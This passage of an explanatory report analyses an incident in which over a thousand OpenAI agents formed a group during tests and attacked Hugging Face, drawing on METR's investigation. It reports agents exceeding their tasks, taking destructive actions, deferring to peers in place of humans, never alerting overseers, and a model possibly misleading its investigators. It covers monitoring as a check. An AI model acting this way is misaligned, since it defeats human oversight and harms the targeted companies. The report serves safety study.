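Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One judged its task impossible and reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another had paused because it thought its plan was unauthorised, but went ahead when a peer with no authority to approve anything sent approval with a six-minute deadline.

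METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns with the group instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The group could still reject a particular tactic. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. The agents apparently never held a similar vote on whether they should be attacking a company at all, since METR describes none.

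### Why they cooperated

Similarity is one likely explanation, since almost all the agents were copies of the same model. They understood very short messages that would have baffled an outsider, and at least two of them independently thought of personal mailboxes. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, argues that similarity also makes "sudden turns" more likely. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two ways this could happen. Bad behaviour could spread from one agent to another, or something in a shared environment could affect all of them at once. In either case, agents that had behaved well elsewhere could change together without any hidden long-term goal, and tests of single agents might not reveal the risk.

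The attack's rapid growth fits this account, but similarity alone does not produce cooperation. When Anthropic gave copies of one model conflicting orders in an experiment, the copies sabotaged one another. Each of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could succeed without preventing another from succeeding.

They also faced the same obstacle. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the group discussed, according to OpenAI. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports the view that this obstacle mattered. In its tests with *ROGUE-AI*, a set of reconstructions of real incidents, agents that could not finish a task again asked for help through a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The replication covered only this first step, so it does not explain the later sacrifices.

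People also help strangers when they face a common emergency. Simon, who has studied communication during disasters, points out that people who lose their usual means of contact often use whatever remains to form new groups, develop rules and help others, even when helping leaves them worse off. The agents might therefore have cooperated even if they had not been copies. But groups that form in a disaster usually dissolve afterwards, so cooperation during a crisis is poor evidence that a group will remain stable.

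Training may explain why the agents readily took orders. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subordinate agents and message them through an official tool. It believes the models carried this habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone. It found rare cases during training, and the more serious ones became more common over one training run. Anderson suggests that serving as subordinates taught agents to defer to one another. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), another reconstruction, found that agents contacted others much more often when told in their instructions that they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers call this only "crude evidence", because a sentence in the instructions is not the same as training.

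Agents that had only learned to obey would likely have made sacrifices mainly when others told them to, while agents that had learned to care about the group's success would likely have made them when they expected the group to benefit. The records contain examples of both. In one line of experiments, the first volunteers came forward soon after a peer suggested the idea, but many later ones had to be recruited. METR's investigation did not cover what in training caused the behaviour, so it cannot settle how much each kind of learning contributed.

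Self-selection probably made the group look more united than OpenAI's agents were in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 in the group were at most about 6% of them. Agents with harder tasks or more time to reason were more likely to find the group. Anderson points out that agents were also unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The agents most likely to object may never have found the group. Any that found it and soon left may also be missing from the 533.

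These explanations are compatible. Hard tasks and self-selection help explain which agents gathered, and their similarity helps explain why they understood one another and changed course together. Training is the most plausible explanation for their deference, but there is still little evidence for it.

### Agreement without a check

The group's stability is hard to judge from a few days. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of something outside the group. By then, all 11 agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but the loss of leaders may not have been the cause, because many ordinary members had stopped too. By the next day, another agent was coordinating some of those that remained.

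OpenAI had erased an earlier meeting place in early July without understanding its significance, but agents created new ones within days. This shows that similar agents in similar circumstances tended to form a group again, but it doesn't show that any particular group could keep its rules and aims for long.

The agents also did not have to compete for anything that only some of them could have. If OpenAI had allowed only one of them to pass, the founder would have had a strong reason not to share its notes. A collective whose members compete for hardware or political power would face a much harder test than this one did.

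METR also had to rely on AI for most of its analysis, because the records were far too long for three people to read. The AI produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators were sometimes slow to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR warns that the analysis may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model was being deliberately misleading.

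The group was nearly unanimous, but it made a basic mistake in believing that the scoring included a check that OpenAI had not used. As a result, its days of work, including the volunteers' sacrifices, went largely toward a problem that did not exist. Simon uses this example to distinguish whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within the limits it was given. The agents coordinated fairly well, but they acted on a false belief and exceeded their limits.

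More dissent might not have corrected the mistaken belief. The agents had taken it from a published description of the test, and an agent that finished its task stopped running before it could tell the others its score. They all lacked the same information, so they could not have learned it by arguing among themselves, but a human at OpenAI could have told them.

Dissent could have done more to prevent the attack, because many agents already knew it was outside their task. The agents that refused mostly left or stayed out of it, so those that remained were more unanimous. Their near-unanimity is therefore better evidence of a shared aim and weak opposition than of a stable collective.

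The most effective check might have been a monitor outside the group. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to go wrong along with them. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It later concluded that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
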